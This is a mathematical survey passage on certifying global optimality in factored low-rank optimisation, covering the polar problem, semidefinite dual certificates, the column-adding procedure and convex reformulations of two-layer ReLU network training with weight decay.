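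## Checking a candidate and adding a column

When the columns of a factor are linearly independent, the rank test is inconclusive. In the worked example, where $Y = \operatorname{diag}(5,3,1)$ and $\lambda = 2$, neither the product $\operatorname{diag}(3,1,0)$ written with two columns nor the product $\operatorname{diag}(3,0,0)$ written with one has a zero column, but only the first solves the convex problem. A different test, which applies to any stationary point, even one that is not a local minimum, distinguishes these cases. If a point fails, the test provides a new column that improves it.

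### A certificate for any stationary point

The proof of the zero-column theorem used local minimality only to obtain the filling inequality and the scaling equality,

$$\langle G, uv^\top\rangle + \lambda\,\theta(u,v) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } u, v, \qquad \langle G,\tilde X\rangle + \lambda P = 0,$$

where $G$ is the gradient of the loss at $\tilde X = \tilde U\tilde V^\top$ and $P$ is the total penalty. Convexity did the rest. As Haeffele and Vidal point out, any point that satisfies both conditions is therefore a global minimum, however the user found it.

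The equality holds at every stationary point when $\theta(u,v)$ is a product of two norms, or half the sum of their squares. At any other point, the user can enforce it by multiplying both factors by $\sqrt\alpha$, with $\alpha \ge 0$ chosen to minimise $\ell(\alpha\tilde X) + \alpha\lambda P$. Choosing $\alpha$ is a convex problem in one variable, and solving it never raises the objective.

That leaves the inequality. For the nuclear norm it reads

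$$-u^\top G v \le \tfrac\lambda2\left(\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2\right) \quad\text{for every } u \text{ and } v.$$

Let $\sigma$ be the largest singular value of $G$. Then $-u^\top Gv \le \sigma\|u\|\|v\| \le \tfrac\sigma2(\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2)$, so the inequality holds if $\sigma \le \lambda$. If $\sigma > \lambda$, it fails for unit vectors $u$ and $v$ with $-u^\top Gv = \sigma$. Appending the columns $\sqrt\varepsilon\,u$ and $\sqrt\varepsilon\,v$ to the factors then lowers the objective by $(\sigma-\lambda)\varepsilon$ to first order. A stationary point of the factored problem therefore solves the convex problem exactly when the largest singular value of the loss gradient is at most $\lambda$.

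In the example, $G$ is $\operatorname{diag}(-2,-2,-1)$ at the two-column point and $\operatorname{diag}(-2,-3,-1)$ at the one-column point. The largest singular values are 2 and 3, so only the two-column point passes. The one-column point is still the best single-column solution. Factors that fail the test do not solve the convex problem, and solving it may require more columns rather than a better search for one column.

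Power iteration finds $\sigma$ using only products of $G$ and $G^\top$ with vectors. In matrix completion, $G$ is zero outside the known entries, so with 10 million ratings each product takes 10 million multiplications, whatever the size of the table. At a nonzero stationary point, the equation $GV = -\lambda U$ implies that $\lambda$ is a singular value of $G$. At a correct solution, $\sigma$ therefore equals $\lambda$, so the test needs a small tolerance for rounding error.

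### The dual matrix of a semidefinite program

For a semidefinite program, the matrix to examine is the dual matrix $S = C - \sum_i\mu_iA_i$, with multipliers $\mu_i$ for which $SR = 0$. As in the proof for Max-Cut, the terms in $\mu_i$ cancel for every feasible $Z$, and

$$\langle C,RR^\top\rangle - \langle C,Z\rangle = \langle S,RR^\top\rangle - \langle S,Z\rangle = -\langle S,Z\rangle.$$

If the smallest eigenvalue of $S$ is non-negative, then $\langle S,Z\rangle \ge 0$ and no feasible matrix has a lower value than $RR^\top$.

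If the smallest eigenvalue of $S$ is $-s < 0$, then $\langle S,Z\rangle \ge -s\operatorname{tr}Z$ for every feasible $Z$, so the value at $R$ exceeds the minimum by at most $s$ times the largest trace of a feasible matrix. In the Max-Cut program every feasible matrix has trace $n$, so the bound is $ns$. With 1,000 nodes and a smallest eigenvalue of $-10^{-6}$, the value is within 0.001 of the minimum. The Max-Cut bound holds at every feasible $R$, stationary or not, because the multipliers $(CX)_{ii}$ always give $\langle S,RR^\top\rangle = 0$. For other programs, Boumal and colleagues add a term proportional to the gradient norm.

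The four-node Max-Cut example of O'Carroll and colleagues illustrates the test on a spurious local minimum, in which nodes 1 and 3 lie at opposite ends of one diameter of a circle and nodes 2 and 4 at opposite ends of the perpendicular one. There $CR = 0$, so $S = C$, whose smallest eigenvalue is $-2$ with eigenvector $(1,-1,1,-1)^\top$. The bound on the gap is $4\cdot2 = 8$, which equals the true gap between 0 and $-8$. We can escape the local minimum by adding $t$ times this eigenvector as a third column and shortening the rest of each row to keep the row's length at one. The objective becomes $-8t^2$, and at $t = 1$ nodes 1 and 3 are at one pole of a sphere and nodes 2 and 4 at the other, which is the optimum.

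A negative eigenvalue of $S$ proves that a point is not optimal only if the multipliers are unique. Boumal and colleagues show that $S$ is positive semidefinite at every solution if the matrices $A_iR$ are linearly independent and the program has no duality gap, meaning that the best lower bound from its dual equals its minimum. Without independence, a solver may return multipliers that fail to certify an optimal point. For example, $R = 0$ is optimal for the problem of minimising $\operatorname{tr}M$ over $2\times2$ positive semidefinite matrices with $m_{11} = m_{22}$ and $m_{12} = 0$, and any multipliers satisfy $SR = 0$ there. Zero multipliers give $S = I$, which certifies optimality, but changing the multiplier on the constraint $m_{11}-m_{22} = 0$ to 2 gives $S = \operatorname{diag}(-1,3)$, which wrongly suggests that the point is not optimal.

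Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) met this difficulty in *(DNN)^2* when they computed bounds on the outputs of small neural networks. Their program requires every entry of $X$ to be non-negative, which makes the multipliers non-unique, so they search for the multipliers that make the smallest eigenvalue of $S$ as large as possible. If that eigenvalue is still negative and the program satisfies a mild regularity condition, the point is not optimal. On a test network with ten hidden neurons, factors with two columns reached the global optimum in 95 per cent of queries, and the search identified those cases. But the search is a semidefinite program as large as the original, so it removes the computational advantage of factoring until someone finds a more efficient way to run it.

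### The polar problem

For a general penalty $\theta$, the test is to find the new pair of columns that would lower the objective fastest. Because $\theta$ has degree 2, it is enough to compare pairs with $\theta(u,v) \le 1$. The polar problem for a matrix $Z$ is

$$\Omega^\circ(Z) = \max_{u,v}\ u^\top Z v \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta(u,v) \le 1,$$

and the filling inequality holds exactly when the test value $\tau = \Omega^\circ(-G/\lambda)$ is at most 1. At a nonzero point that satisfies the scaling equality, $\tau$ is never below 1, since the existing columns already achieve that value.

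How hard the polar problem is depends on the penalty:

| Penalty $\theta(u,v)$ | Polar problem |
|---|---|
| $\tfrac12(\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2)$ or $\|u\|\,\|v\|$ | Largest singular value of $Z$ |
| $\|u\|_1\|v\|_1$ | Largest absolute value of an entry of $Z$ |
| $\|u\|_\infty\|v\|_\infty$ | NP-hard |

Here $\|u\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value of an entry of $u$. With this norm, the maximum is reached by vectors whose entries are all $\pm1$. Once $u$ is fixed, the best $v$ has the signs of $Z^\top u$, so the hard part is choosing the signs of $u$. If $Z$ has 50 rows, there are about $10^{15}$ choices.

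For non-negative factors, $u$ and $v$ range over non-negative vectors only. The earlier example, with two equal columns $(\sqrt{1.5},0,0)^\top$ in each factor, was a local minimum whose dependent columns did not show that it was not global. At that point $-G/\lambda = \operatorname{diag}(1,1.5,0.5)$, and the best $u$ and $v$ are both the second coordinate vector. That vector is non-negative, so $\tau = 1.5 > 1$ and the point fails the check.

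When no exact method for the polar problem is known, the user can bound its value from both sides. Any pair with $\theta(u,v) \le 1$ and $u^\top(-G/\lambda)v > 1$ proves that the candidate is not optimal and serves as a new column, but a search that finds no such pair does not prove optimality. To get an upper bound, the user stacks $u$ on $v$ and writes the problem in terms of the product of this vector with its transpose, a positive semidefinite matrix of rank 1. Dropping the rank condition leaves a convex problem, and if its value is at most 1, the candidate is optimal. This relaxation is exact for the nuclear norm, but for other penalties its value may exceed the true one. It also requires a matrix of side $m+n$, and factoring was meant to avoid matrices of that size.

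### Bounding the distance from the optimum

A test value slightly above 1 means that the point is nearly optimal. Let $\hat X$ solve the convex problem, and let $\mu \ge 0$ be the smallest curvature of the loss. For a point that satisfies the scaling equality, convexity gives

$$f(\tilde U,\tilde V) \le \ell(\hat X) - \langle G,\hat X\rangle - \tfrac\mu2\|\tilde X-\hat X\|_F^2.$$

Now write $\hat X$ as the sum of column pairs with the lowest total penalty. Each pair satisfies $-u^\top Gv \le \lambda\tau\,\theta(u,v)$, so $-\langle G,\hat X\rangle \le \lambda\tau\,\Omega(\hat X)$. Subtracting the optimal value $f^* = \ell(\hat X)+\lambda\Omega(\hat X)$ leaves

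$$f(\tilde U,\tilde V) - f^* \le \lambda(\tau-1)\,\Omega(\hat X) - \tfrac\mu2\|\tilde X-\hat X\|_F^2.$$

This is Haeffele and Vidal's bound. An upper bound on the polar value can replace $\tau$. If $\hat X = 0$, the right side is at most zero, so every point that satisfies the scaling equality is optimal. In the worked example this happens when $\lambda \ge 5$.

The formula contains the unknown $\hat X$, but if the loss is never negative, then $\lambda\Omega(\hat X) \le f^*$. Dropping the curvature term then gives the lower bound $f^* \ge f(\tilde U,\tilde V)/\tau$, which the user can compute. A test value of $\tau = 1.01$ therefore shows that the objective is within about 1 per cent of the minimum.

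### The column-adding procedure

Haeffele and Vidal turn the theorem into a procedure for reaching a global minimum:

1. Descend from the current factors to a local minimum.
2. If some pair of columns $(u_i,v_i)$ is zero, stop.
3. Otherwise, look for numbers $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_r$, not all zero, with $\sum_i\beta_iu_iv_i^\top = 0$. If they exist, scale them so that the smallest is $-1$, and multiply each $u_i$ and $v_i$ by $\sqrt{1+\beta_i}$.
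4. If no such numbers exist, append a zero column to both factors.
5. Return to step 1.

Stopping in step 2 is safe because of the zero-column theorem. Step 3 merges redundant column pairs. The new product, $\sum_i(1+\beta_i)u_iv_i^\top$, equals the old one. The penalty changes by $\sum_i\beta_i\theta(u_i,v_i)$, which must be zero, because otherwise a small move towards $\beta$ or $-\beta$ would lower the objective, which is impossible at a local minimum. The objective therefore stays constant throughout the move, which ends with the column pair with $\beta_i = -1$ equal to zero. For the two equal non-negative columns, $\beta = (1,-1)$ gives the move described earlier, which sets the second column to zero.

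To find the $\beta_i$, the user can form the $r\times r$ matrix with entries $(u_i^\top u_j)(v_i^\top v_j)$, the inner products of the rank-one matrices. Suitable $\beta_i$ exist exactly when this matrix is singular, so the user never has to form the full product.

Step 4 does not change the objective. If the enlarged point is a local minimum, the next pass stops there; otherwise, the objective can fall further.

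Step 1 is the most likely to fail. For a smooth penalty, the gradient with respect to the new column is zero after step 4, so gradient descent does not move. Haeffele and Vidal warn that finding a descent direction from such a point can require solving the polar problem. A practical version solves the polar problem directly, stops if $\tau \le 1$, and otherwise appends the best pair scaled by $\sqrt t$, choosing $t$ by line search. For the nuclear norm, this pair consists of the leading singular vectors of $-G$. With the loss $\tfrac12\|X-Y\|_F^2$, the objective changes by $-(\sigma-\lambda)t+\tfrac12t^2$. This is minimised at $t = \sigma-\lambda$, which lowers the objective by $\tfrac12(\sigma-\lambda)^2$.

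### The example with one column

With $r = 1$ in the worked example, descent from almost any start ends at $U = V = (\sqrt3,0,0)^\top$, where the product is $\operatorname{diag}(3,0,0)$ and the objective is 13. Neither factor has a zero column, and with only one pair of columns there is nothing to merge. Since $-G/\lambda = \operatorname{diag}(1,1.5,0.5)$, the test value is 1.5, above the allowed 1, and the best new pair lies along the second axis. The formula gives $t = 3-2 = 1$, so both factors gain the column $(0,1,0)^\top$ and the objective drops by 0.5 to 12.5. Now $-G/\lambda = \operatorname{diag}(1,1,0.5)$, so the test value is 1, which is allowed, and the procedure stops.

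The table compares the bounds with the true values. It also includes the zero matrix as an earlier starting point, from which the same rule adds the first column with $t = 5-2 = 3$.

| Product | Value | Test value $\tau$ | Haeffele and Vidal's bound on the gap | Bound without knowing $\hat X$ | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0$ | 17.5 | 2.5 | 7 | 10.5 | 5 |
| $\operatorname{diag}(3,0,0)$ | 13 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 4.33 | 0.5 |
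| $\operatorname{diag}(3,1,0)$ | 12.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the one-column point, the bound is $2\cdot0.5\cdot4 - \tfrac12 = 3.5$, seven times the true gap, because it applies the worst rate, 1.5, to all four units of the solution's nuclear norm. Three of those units lie along the first axis, where the rate is 1 and nothing remains to gain. Counting only the unit along the second axis gives $2\cdot0.5\cdot1-\tfrac12 = 0.5$, which is exact. Since the bound can be this loose, a large value does not show that a point is far from optimal, though a value near zero does show that its objective is close to the optimum.

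### Why the procedure ends

Each pass that does not stop lowers the objective, so the procedure never returns to an earlier local minimum. Haeffele and Vidal also conclude that the number of columns $r$ never exceeds $mn+1$, unless it was larger at the start. Each matrix $u_iv_i^\top$ has $mn$ entries, so more than $mn$ of them are always linearly dependent. Once $r > mn$, step 3 therefore always succeeds and step 4 never runs.

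Their proof does not bound the number of passes, but for a squared error with the nuclear norm penalty that number is finite. The objective is then a polynomial, which takes only finitely many values at its stationary points. If $r$ is bounded, the objective can fall from one such value to another only finitely many times.

The same argument shows that, for a fixed $r > mn$, a path along which the objective never rises leads from any starting point with a finite value to a global minimum. The path first descends to a local minimum. If that minimum is not global, merging columns at constant objective value produces a zero column, and the objective can then decrease further without adding a column. Repeating these steps leads to a global minimum. Local minima that are not global may remain, but only on flat stretches that connect to a descending path. A descent method can still stop on such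 a stretch because the objective is constant along it.

This guarantee covers every penalty that the zero-column theorem allows, but for a $1{,}000\times1{,}000$ matrix it requires more than a million columns, and the factors would then have 2,000 times as many entries as $X$. For the nuclear norm, $r > \min(m,n)$ is enough, or 1,001 columns here. One of the factors then has dependent columns, so every second-order stationary point is globally optimal.

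### Adding columns in practice

Journée and colleagues had used the same idea for semidefinite programs in 2008. Their algorithm finds a local minimum, computes the smallest eigenvalue of $S$, and stops if it is at least $-10^{-12}$. Otherwise it appends a zero column to $R$ and descends along the eigenvector. It stops by $r = n$, because a square $R$ with independent columns is invertible, so $SR = 0$ implies $S = 0$. In their tests on Max-Cut and sparse principal component analysis, it stopped at $r$ far below $n$.

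Journée and colleagues apply the rank test, which takes less computation, only to the first local minimum. A run that starts below the solution's rank and adds one column at a time reaches the solution with linearly independent columns, so the rank test would miss it. The test also gives no direction for leaving a suboptimal point. Appending a column to the current point keeps the progress already made, whereas Bach and colleagues start afresh and lose it.

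Robotics researchers call this loop the Riemannian staircase. They use it to estimate a robot's path and surroundings from noisy sensor data, where an ordinary local search can return a badly wrong map without warning. In *Certifiable Factor Graph Optimization*, Xu, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) built the loop into a standard robotics software library, which cut the time needed to implement such an estimator from months to hours. Few columns are usually enough. *XM4D* (2026) applies the loop to reconstructing moving scenes, where the matrix has $3T$ rows and the solution has rank 3 if the relaxation is exact. In the worst case the loop reaches $r = 3T$ columns, but it typically stops at three or four.

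Restricted isometry results for matrix sensing partly explain this, because under their conditions the first or second test succeeds. Adding columns can take a problem outside those conditions, but Zhang (2026) points out in *Sharp Restricted Isometry Thresholds for Global Minima of Rank-Restricted Matrix LASSO* that the test still certifies any solution the procedure reaches.

The staircase also avoids the slow convergence that spare columns cause, since it adds a column only after solving the current problem. Zhang and colleagues point out that this helps less when the singular values fall off gradually, for example like $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \dots$, as they do in much real data. Each added column is then shorter than the one before, and gradient descent slows almost as much as it does with spare columns.

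### Two starts on simulated brain recordings

Haeffele and Vidal tested their framework on calcium imaging, a microscopy technique in which neurons light up when they fire. They simulated a film of 200 frames, each $120\times125$ pixels, with 19 separate regions that each fired five times, and added noise with about 40 times the power of the signal. In the factored model, each column of $U$ holds the firing times of one structure and the matching column of $V$ holds its shape. The penalty favours few columns, sparse columns and shapes with smooth interiors.

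The solver ran from two very different starting points. One had 200 columns, with $U$ equal to the identity matrix, and the other had 50 columns, with random numbers between 0 and 1 in $U$. $V$ was zero in both. The relative difference between the final objective values was $3.9\times10^{-5}$, and both runs recovered the true regions and firing times accurately. Some columns differed between the runs, because splitting a column pair into proportional copies leaves the objective unchanged.

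The agreement between the two runs makes it less likely that either was stuck at an isolated bad local minimum, but it does not certify either result as globally optimal. Both runs used far fewer columns than the 3 million entries of the film matrix. The solver alternates between the factors and guarantees only a critical point, so two runs can stop at similar values above the minimum. Haeffele and Vidal report no polar value for these runs, and the polar problem for this mixture of norms has no simple formula. They also tuned the penalty weights by hand on this one simulated film, so the accuracy of the recovered regions partly reflects that tuning.

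## Two-layer neural networks with weight decay

A two-layer neural network has one layer of hidden units. Each hidden unit applies a fixed function to a weighted sum of the inputs, and each output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' values. Training with weight decay minimises the loss on the training data plus $\lambda/2$ times the sum of the squared weights. Each hidden unit corresponds to one pair of columns in the factored problem, and a zero column corresponds to a zero unit, whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero.

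### Linear units

Let the rows of the $n\times d$ matrix $A$ be the training inputs, and let the network have $r$ hidden units and $c$ outputs. Unit $i$ has incoming weights $u_i$, a vector of length $d$, and outgoing weights $v_i$, a vector of length $c$. If the units are linear, so that each one simply passes on its weighted sum, unit $i$ adds $Au_iv_i^\top$ to the $n\times c$ matrix of outputs. Training then minimises

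$$L(AUV^\top) + \tfrac\lambda2\left(\|U\|_F^2+\|V\|_F^2\right),$$

where $L$ is the loss as a function of the outputs. If $L$ is convex, so is $\ell(X) = L(AX)$, and this is exactly the factored nuclear norm problem. The matrix $X = UV^\top$ is the linear map from inputs to outputs. Weight decay on the two layers therefore has the same effect as a nuclear norm penalty on the map, and the number of hidden units only limits its rank.

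All the earlier results apply here. For instance, if $L$ is twice differentiable and the network has more hidden units than the smaller of $d$ and $c$, every second-order stationary point is a global minimum. A linear network with 784 inputs and 10 outputs meets the width condition with 11 or more hidden units.

Li and Huang (2026), in *Task-Driven Kernel Flows*, apply the same idea to the last layer of a deep network, treating its input features as free variables. With weight decay $\lambda$ on the last layer and $\mu$ on the features, the penalty on the output matrix is $\sqrt{\lambda\mu}$ times its nuclear norm. At a stationary point, every feature vector is a linear combination of the rows of the last layer's weight matrix, so in a ten-class problem the training examples' features span at most ten dimensions. Treating the features as free variables is an idealisation, since a real network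 cannot choose each example's features independently.

### ReLU units

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) outputs $(t)_+ = \max(t,0)$, the positive part of its weighted sum $t$. Unit $i$ now contributes $(Au_i)_+v_i^\top$, with the positive part taken entry by entry. This contribution does not depend only on $u_iv_i^\top$, because flipping the signs of both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves that product unchanged but makes the unit respond to different inputs. The network is therefore not a matrix factorisation.

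Multiplying a unit's weights $u$ and $v$ by $\alpha \ge 0$ still multiplies both its contribution and its weight decay by $\alpha^2$. In their 2015 paper, Haeffele and Vidal use this to extend the zero-column theorem. The outputs $\sum_i(Au_i)_+v_i^\top$ replace $UV^\top$, and the proof is otherwise the same because it uses only this scaling and the convexity and differentiability of the loss. So if a local minimum of the training objective contains a zero unit, it is a global minimum, and no wider network of the same kind achieves a lower objective. The loss must be differentiable in the outputs, but the outputs need not be differentiable in the weights, so the theorem allows the kink in the ReLU. It also covers biases if weight decay applies to them, since a bias is a weight on an extra input that always equals 1.

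With $G$ now the gradient of $L$ with respect to the outputs, the filling inequality is

$$\langle G,(Au)_+v^\top\rangle + \tfrac\lambda2\left(\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2\right) \ge 0 \quad\text{for every } u \text{ and } v.$$

### An example with two inputs

Take two training inputs, $+1$ and $-1$, both with target 2. The loss is half the sum of squared errors, $\lambda = 1$, and the network has no bias. A unit with a positive incoming weight responds only to the input $+1$, and a unit with a negative incoming weight responds only to $-1$.

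With one unit and $u>0$, the objective is $\tfrac12(uv-2)^2 + 2 + \tfrac12(u^2+v^2)$. The constant 2 is the loss on the input $-1$, which this unit cannot reduce. The minimum is 3.5, at $u=v=1$. Adding a second unit with $u=-1$ and $v=1$ reduces the loss on the input $-1$. Both outputs are then 1, and the objective is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12+2 = 3$.

Now add a third unit with both weights zero. The gradient of the loss is $-1$ on each output, so giving this unit weights $u$ and $v$ changes the objective, to second order in the weights, by

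$$\tfrac12(u^2+v^2) - |u|v = \tfrac12(|u|-v)^2 \ge 0.$$

Adding a unit cannot lower the objective, so 3 is the minimum over networks of all widths. The one-unit solution fails the same test, because adding a unit with $u=-t$ and $v=t$ changes the objective by $\tfrac12t^4-t^2$. This change is lowest at $t=1$, where the objective reaches 3.

| Units, as pairs $(u,v)$ | Outputs for $+1$ and $-1$ | Objective | Local minimum? |
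|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | 0, 0 | 4 | No |
| $(1,1)$ | 1, 0 | 3.5 | Yes, the best with one unit |
| $(1,1)$, $(0,0)$ | 1, 0 | 3.5 | No |
| $(\tfrac1{\sqrt2},\tfrac1{\sqrt2})$ twice | 1, 0 | 3.5 | Yes, but spurious |
| $(1,1)$, $(-1,1)$ | 1, 1 | 3 | Yes, global |
| $(1,1)$, $(-1,1)$, $(0,0)$ | 1, 1 | 3 | Yes, global by the theorem |

The fourth row is a local minimum with objective 3.5, although two units are enough to reach 3. Both units have positive incoming weights, and small changes keep those weights positive, so the output for $-1$ stays at zero and the objective cannot fall below 3.5. The two units are identical, so their columns are linearly dependent. In a linear network this would prove the point optimal, but in a ReLU network it does not. The two units can be merged into a single unit $(1,1)$ without changing the objective, which leaves a zero unit from which the objective can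 fall.

### Why the test is hard for ReLU units

For a given $u$, the best $v$ points along $-G^\top(Au)_+$. The filling inequality therefore holds exactly when

$$\|G^\top(Au)_+\| \le \lambda \quad\text{for every } u \text{ of length one}.$$

For linear units the left side would be $\|G^\top Au\|$, whose largest value is the largest singular value of $G^\top A$, and power iteration finds it quickly. With ReLU units the expression changes form whenever a change in $u$ switches the unit on or off for some input, so it can have many local maxima. If the network has one output, each set of active inputs gives an easy convex problem, but there may be an enormous number of sets. With several outputs, the problem is hard even for a single set of active inputs, because it is principal component analysis restricted to a cone.

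Appending a zero unit and continuing the descent, as in the column-adding procedure, doesn't make the check easier. The gradient with respect to the new unit is zero, and the objective generally has no second derivative at that point, so the user cannot look for a negative eigenvalue of the Hessian.

A zero unit in a trained network does not by itself show that the network is globally optimal. A dead unit, whose weighted sum is negative on every training input, outputs zero on all of them and receives no gradient from the loss, so weight decay shrinks its weights towards zero. The network can then end up at a saddle point. To check, the user can restart the unit with small random weights in several directions and see whether any of them grow.

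Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025), in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*, study $d$ training points in $d\ge3$ dimensions, with labels given by the inner product with one fixed vector. They prove that, from very small random weights and with a small $\lambda$, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) converges with probability at least $1-(3/4)^r$ to a network whose active units all point in the same direction. For $r\ge2$ this network is never a global minimum. If any unit has died, the network is a saddle point, and the probability that none has died falls exponentially with the width.

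### Spurious minima when no unit is spare

Spurious minima also occur in networks without dead units, even with unlimited data. In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) studied ReLU networks that learn from the outputs of another ReLU network, the teacher. They recount that Safran and Shamir proved in 2018, with a computer-assisted construction, that such problems have spurious local minima. Their own study uses Gaussian inputs, a teacher with 17 hidden units whose weight vectors are perpendicular, outgoing weights all equal to 1, and no weight decay.

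A student network with 17 units can copy the teacher exactly, but usually doesn't. Some of its units end up pointing away from the teacher's vectors. The other units adjust to cancel the resulting error, and this adjustment holds the reversed units in place. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 random starts that ended in each kind of minimum, and the remaining runs fell outside these groups.

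| Student units | Global minimum | 1 reversed | 2 reversed | 3 reversed | 4 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 13.1 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 18.9 | 7.6 |
| 18 | 59.3 | 0 | 2.1 | 10.8 | 9.0 |
| 19 | 99.6 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0 |

When gradient descent also trained the outgoing weights, 13, 68 and 99 per cent of runs reached the global minimum.

The zero-unit argument applies here even without weight decay. With the outgoing weights fixed, a unit's output scales with degree 1 in its incoming weights, and a penalty of zero scales with any degree. A spurious minimum for 17 units therefore stops being a minimum once the student gains a zero unit. Huang and colleagues observed this when they perturbed such points, which were stable with 17 units and unstable with more. Any spurious minima with 18 units must have no zero units. Huang and colleagues found that these are new configurations, which cannot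 come from adding a zero unit to a smaller network.

### Training as a convex problem

Mert Pilanci and Tolga Ergen showed in 2020 that training a two-layer ReLU network with weight decay is equivalent to a much larger convex problem. *The Convex Landscape of Neural Networks* (Ergen and Pilanci, 2023) gives an extended version. The derivation below is for a network with one output.

1. The activation pattern of a unit records which training inputs switch it on. Write it as a diagonal matrix $D$ with a 1 for each active input and a 0 for each inactive one.
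2. As long as the unit keeps this pattern, $(Au)_+ = DAu$, which is linear in $u$. The unit keeps it if $(2D-I)Au \ge 0$, which requires a non-negative weighted sum on the active inputs and a non-positive one on the others. The vectors $u$ that satisfy this form a convex cone.
3. The unit's contribution $DAuv$ depends only on $w = uv$. Of all ways to split $w$ into $u$ and $v$, the one with the least weight decay gives both factors length $\sqrt{\|w\|}$, and its penalty is $\lambda\|w\|$.
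4. If two units share a pattern and the sign of their outgoing weight, adding their vectors $w$ gives one unit with the same output and no more penalty, so a single vector for each pattern and sign is enough.

Let $D_1,\dots,D_P$ be all the patterns that a single unit can have on the data, and let $K_i$ be the cone for pattern $i$. With $w_i$ for units with positive outgoing weights and $w_i'$ for units with negative ones, the convex problem is

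$$\min_{w_i,\,w_i'\in K_i}\ L\Big(\sum_{i=1}^P D_iA(w_i-w_i')\Big) + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^P\left(\|w_i\|+\|w_i'\|\right).$$

The penalty, known as the group lasso, sets most of these vectors to zero. Each nonzero vector becomes a hidden unit with $u = w/\sqrt{\|w\|}$ and $v = \pm\sqrt{\|w\|}$. The network's training problem has the same minimum value as the convex problem if the network's width is at least the number of nonzero vectors in a solution to the convex problem.

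In the example with inputs $+1$ and $-1$, two patterns matter, one for each input. Negative outgoing weights cannot help because both targets are positive. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the lengths of the two remaining vectors, the problem is to minimise $\tfrac12(s_1-2)^2+\tfrac12(s_2-2)^2+s_1+s_2$ over $s_1,s_2\ge 0$. The solution is $s_1=s_2=1$ with value 3, which gives the two units found above. *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape* (2026) uses the corresponding four-variable problem for a data set with one-dimensional inputs. That problem has a single solution, which the paper uses to determine which optimal networks are connected by a continuous path of optimal networks.

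Step 4 depends on weight decay. *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) penalises how strongly the output can respond to a change in the input, and its convex problem allows the same pattern to appear several times.

### What makes a stationary point bad

Ergen and Pilanci also prove that each stationary point of the original network solves the convex problem restricted to the activation patterns of the network's units. For example, the trap with two identical units solves the problem that contains only the pattern for the input $+1$, and the minimum of that problem is 3.5. A stationary point is therefore suboptimal only if its units lack a pattern needed for the optimum.

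Boursier and colleagues use this to estimate how wide a network must be. Some optimal network has at most $n+1$ nonzero units. If a random initialization contains enough units with each of the optimal network's patterns, the trained network can reach a global minimum without any unit changing its pattern. Getting these patterns by chance takes about as many units as there are possible patterns, which is of order $\min(n^d,2^n)$, up to a logarithmic factor. At that width, nearly every region, meaning a fixed assignment of patterns to units, contains a global minimum and no spurious local minimum. Without weight decay, a width of about $n/d$ is enough to make regions with spurious minima rare, because many networks fit the data exactly but few do so with the smallest weights.

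The requirement is necessary for some training sets. If the training inputs are perpendicular to each other, gradient flow never changes a unit's activation pattern, so the right patterns must be present at the start. With 40 such inputs, half with positive and half with negative labels, 1,000 hidden units, and $\lambda$ not too large, gradient flow reaches a global minimum with probability at most $1000/2^{20}$, or about 0.1 per cent, whatever the scale of the initial weights. Boursier and colleagues do not establish how far above the minimum the other runs end, but suggest that the gap may often be small.

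### Counting and sampling patterns

The number of patterns depends on the rank $\rho$ of the data matrix:

$$P \le 2\sum_{k=0}^{\rho-1}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

For 100 training examples with two inputs, $P$ is at most 200. With ten inputs the bound is about $3.8\times10^{12}$. For fixed $\rho$ the convex problem can be solved in time polynomial in $n$, but the time grows exponentially with $\rho$. No algorithm can avoid this unless $\mathsf{P} = \mathsf{NP}$, even for networks with two hidden units. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter to every patch of an image, $\rho$ is at most the number of weights in a filter, so $P$ stays polynomial in $n$.

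One way to reduce $P$ is to compute the patterns from a low-rank approximation of the data. Ergen and Pilanci prove that if the loss has slope at most $M$ and the largest singular value left out is $\sigma$, the resulting network's objective is at most $(1+M\sigma/\lambda)^2$ times the minimum. If $M\sigma = 0.1\lambda$, the objective is at most 21 per cent above the minimum.

The user can also sample patterns by drawing random vectors $u$ and recording which inputs they activate. If each of the $P$ patterns has probability at least $p$, then $\ln(P/\varepsilon)/p$ draws find all of them with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Ergen and Pilanci's example has three inputs, $(2,2)$, $(3,3)$ and $(1,0)$. The first two lie on the same ray, so they are always activated together and only four of the eight conceivable patterns occur. The rarest has probability $1/8$, so 48 draws find all four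 with probability 99 per cent. In high dimensions the rarest patterns are so improbable that users sample only some of the patterns and lose the guarantee.

Sparse weights also reduce the number of activation patterns. If each unit may use only two of the ten inputs, 100 examples allow at most 200 patterns for each of the 45 pairs of inputs, or 9,000 in total. *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) uses this reduction to solve the convex problem exactly on large data sets.

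### Factoring the convex problem

With several outputs, the vector for each pattern becomes a $d\times c$ matrix $Z_i$. The penalty on $Z_i$ is like the nuclear norm, except that the left factors must lie in the cone $K_i$, and this constrained norm is NP-hard to compute. Sahiner, Ergen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Convex Neural Networks with Burer-Monteiro Factorization*, avoid computing it by factoring each $Z_i$ as $U_iV_i^\top$ with $r$ columns:

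$$\min\ L\Big(\sum_{i=1}^P D_iAU_iV_i^\top\Big) + \tfrac\lambda2\sum_{i=1}^P\left(\|U_i\|_F^2+\|V_i\|_F^2\right),$$

where the columns of $U_i$ must lie in $K_i$. For linear units there is only one block, with no constraint, and this is the original network.

They also treat gated ReLU units, in which a fixed, untrained vector decides which inputs switch the unit on. The cone constraint then disappears, and the penalty for each activation pattern is an ordinary nuclear norm.

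Sahiner and colleagues state that, for this family, every local minimum is global if $r \ge d+c$. They also state that, if the loss is twice differentiable, every local minimum whose stacked factor ($U$ on top of $V$) is rank-deficient is global. For linear and gated units, both guarantees follow from the argument for symmetric factors, provided that each pattern's block has dependent columns. Having more than $\min(d,c)$ columns per pattern ensures this.

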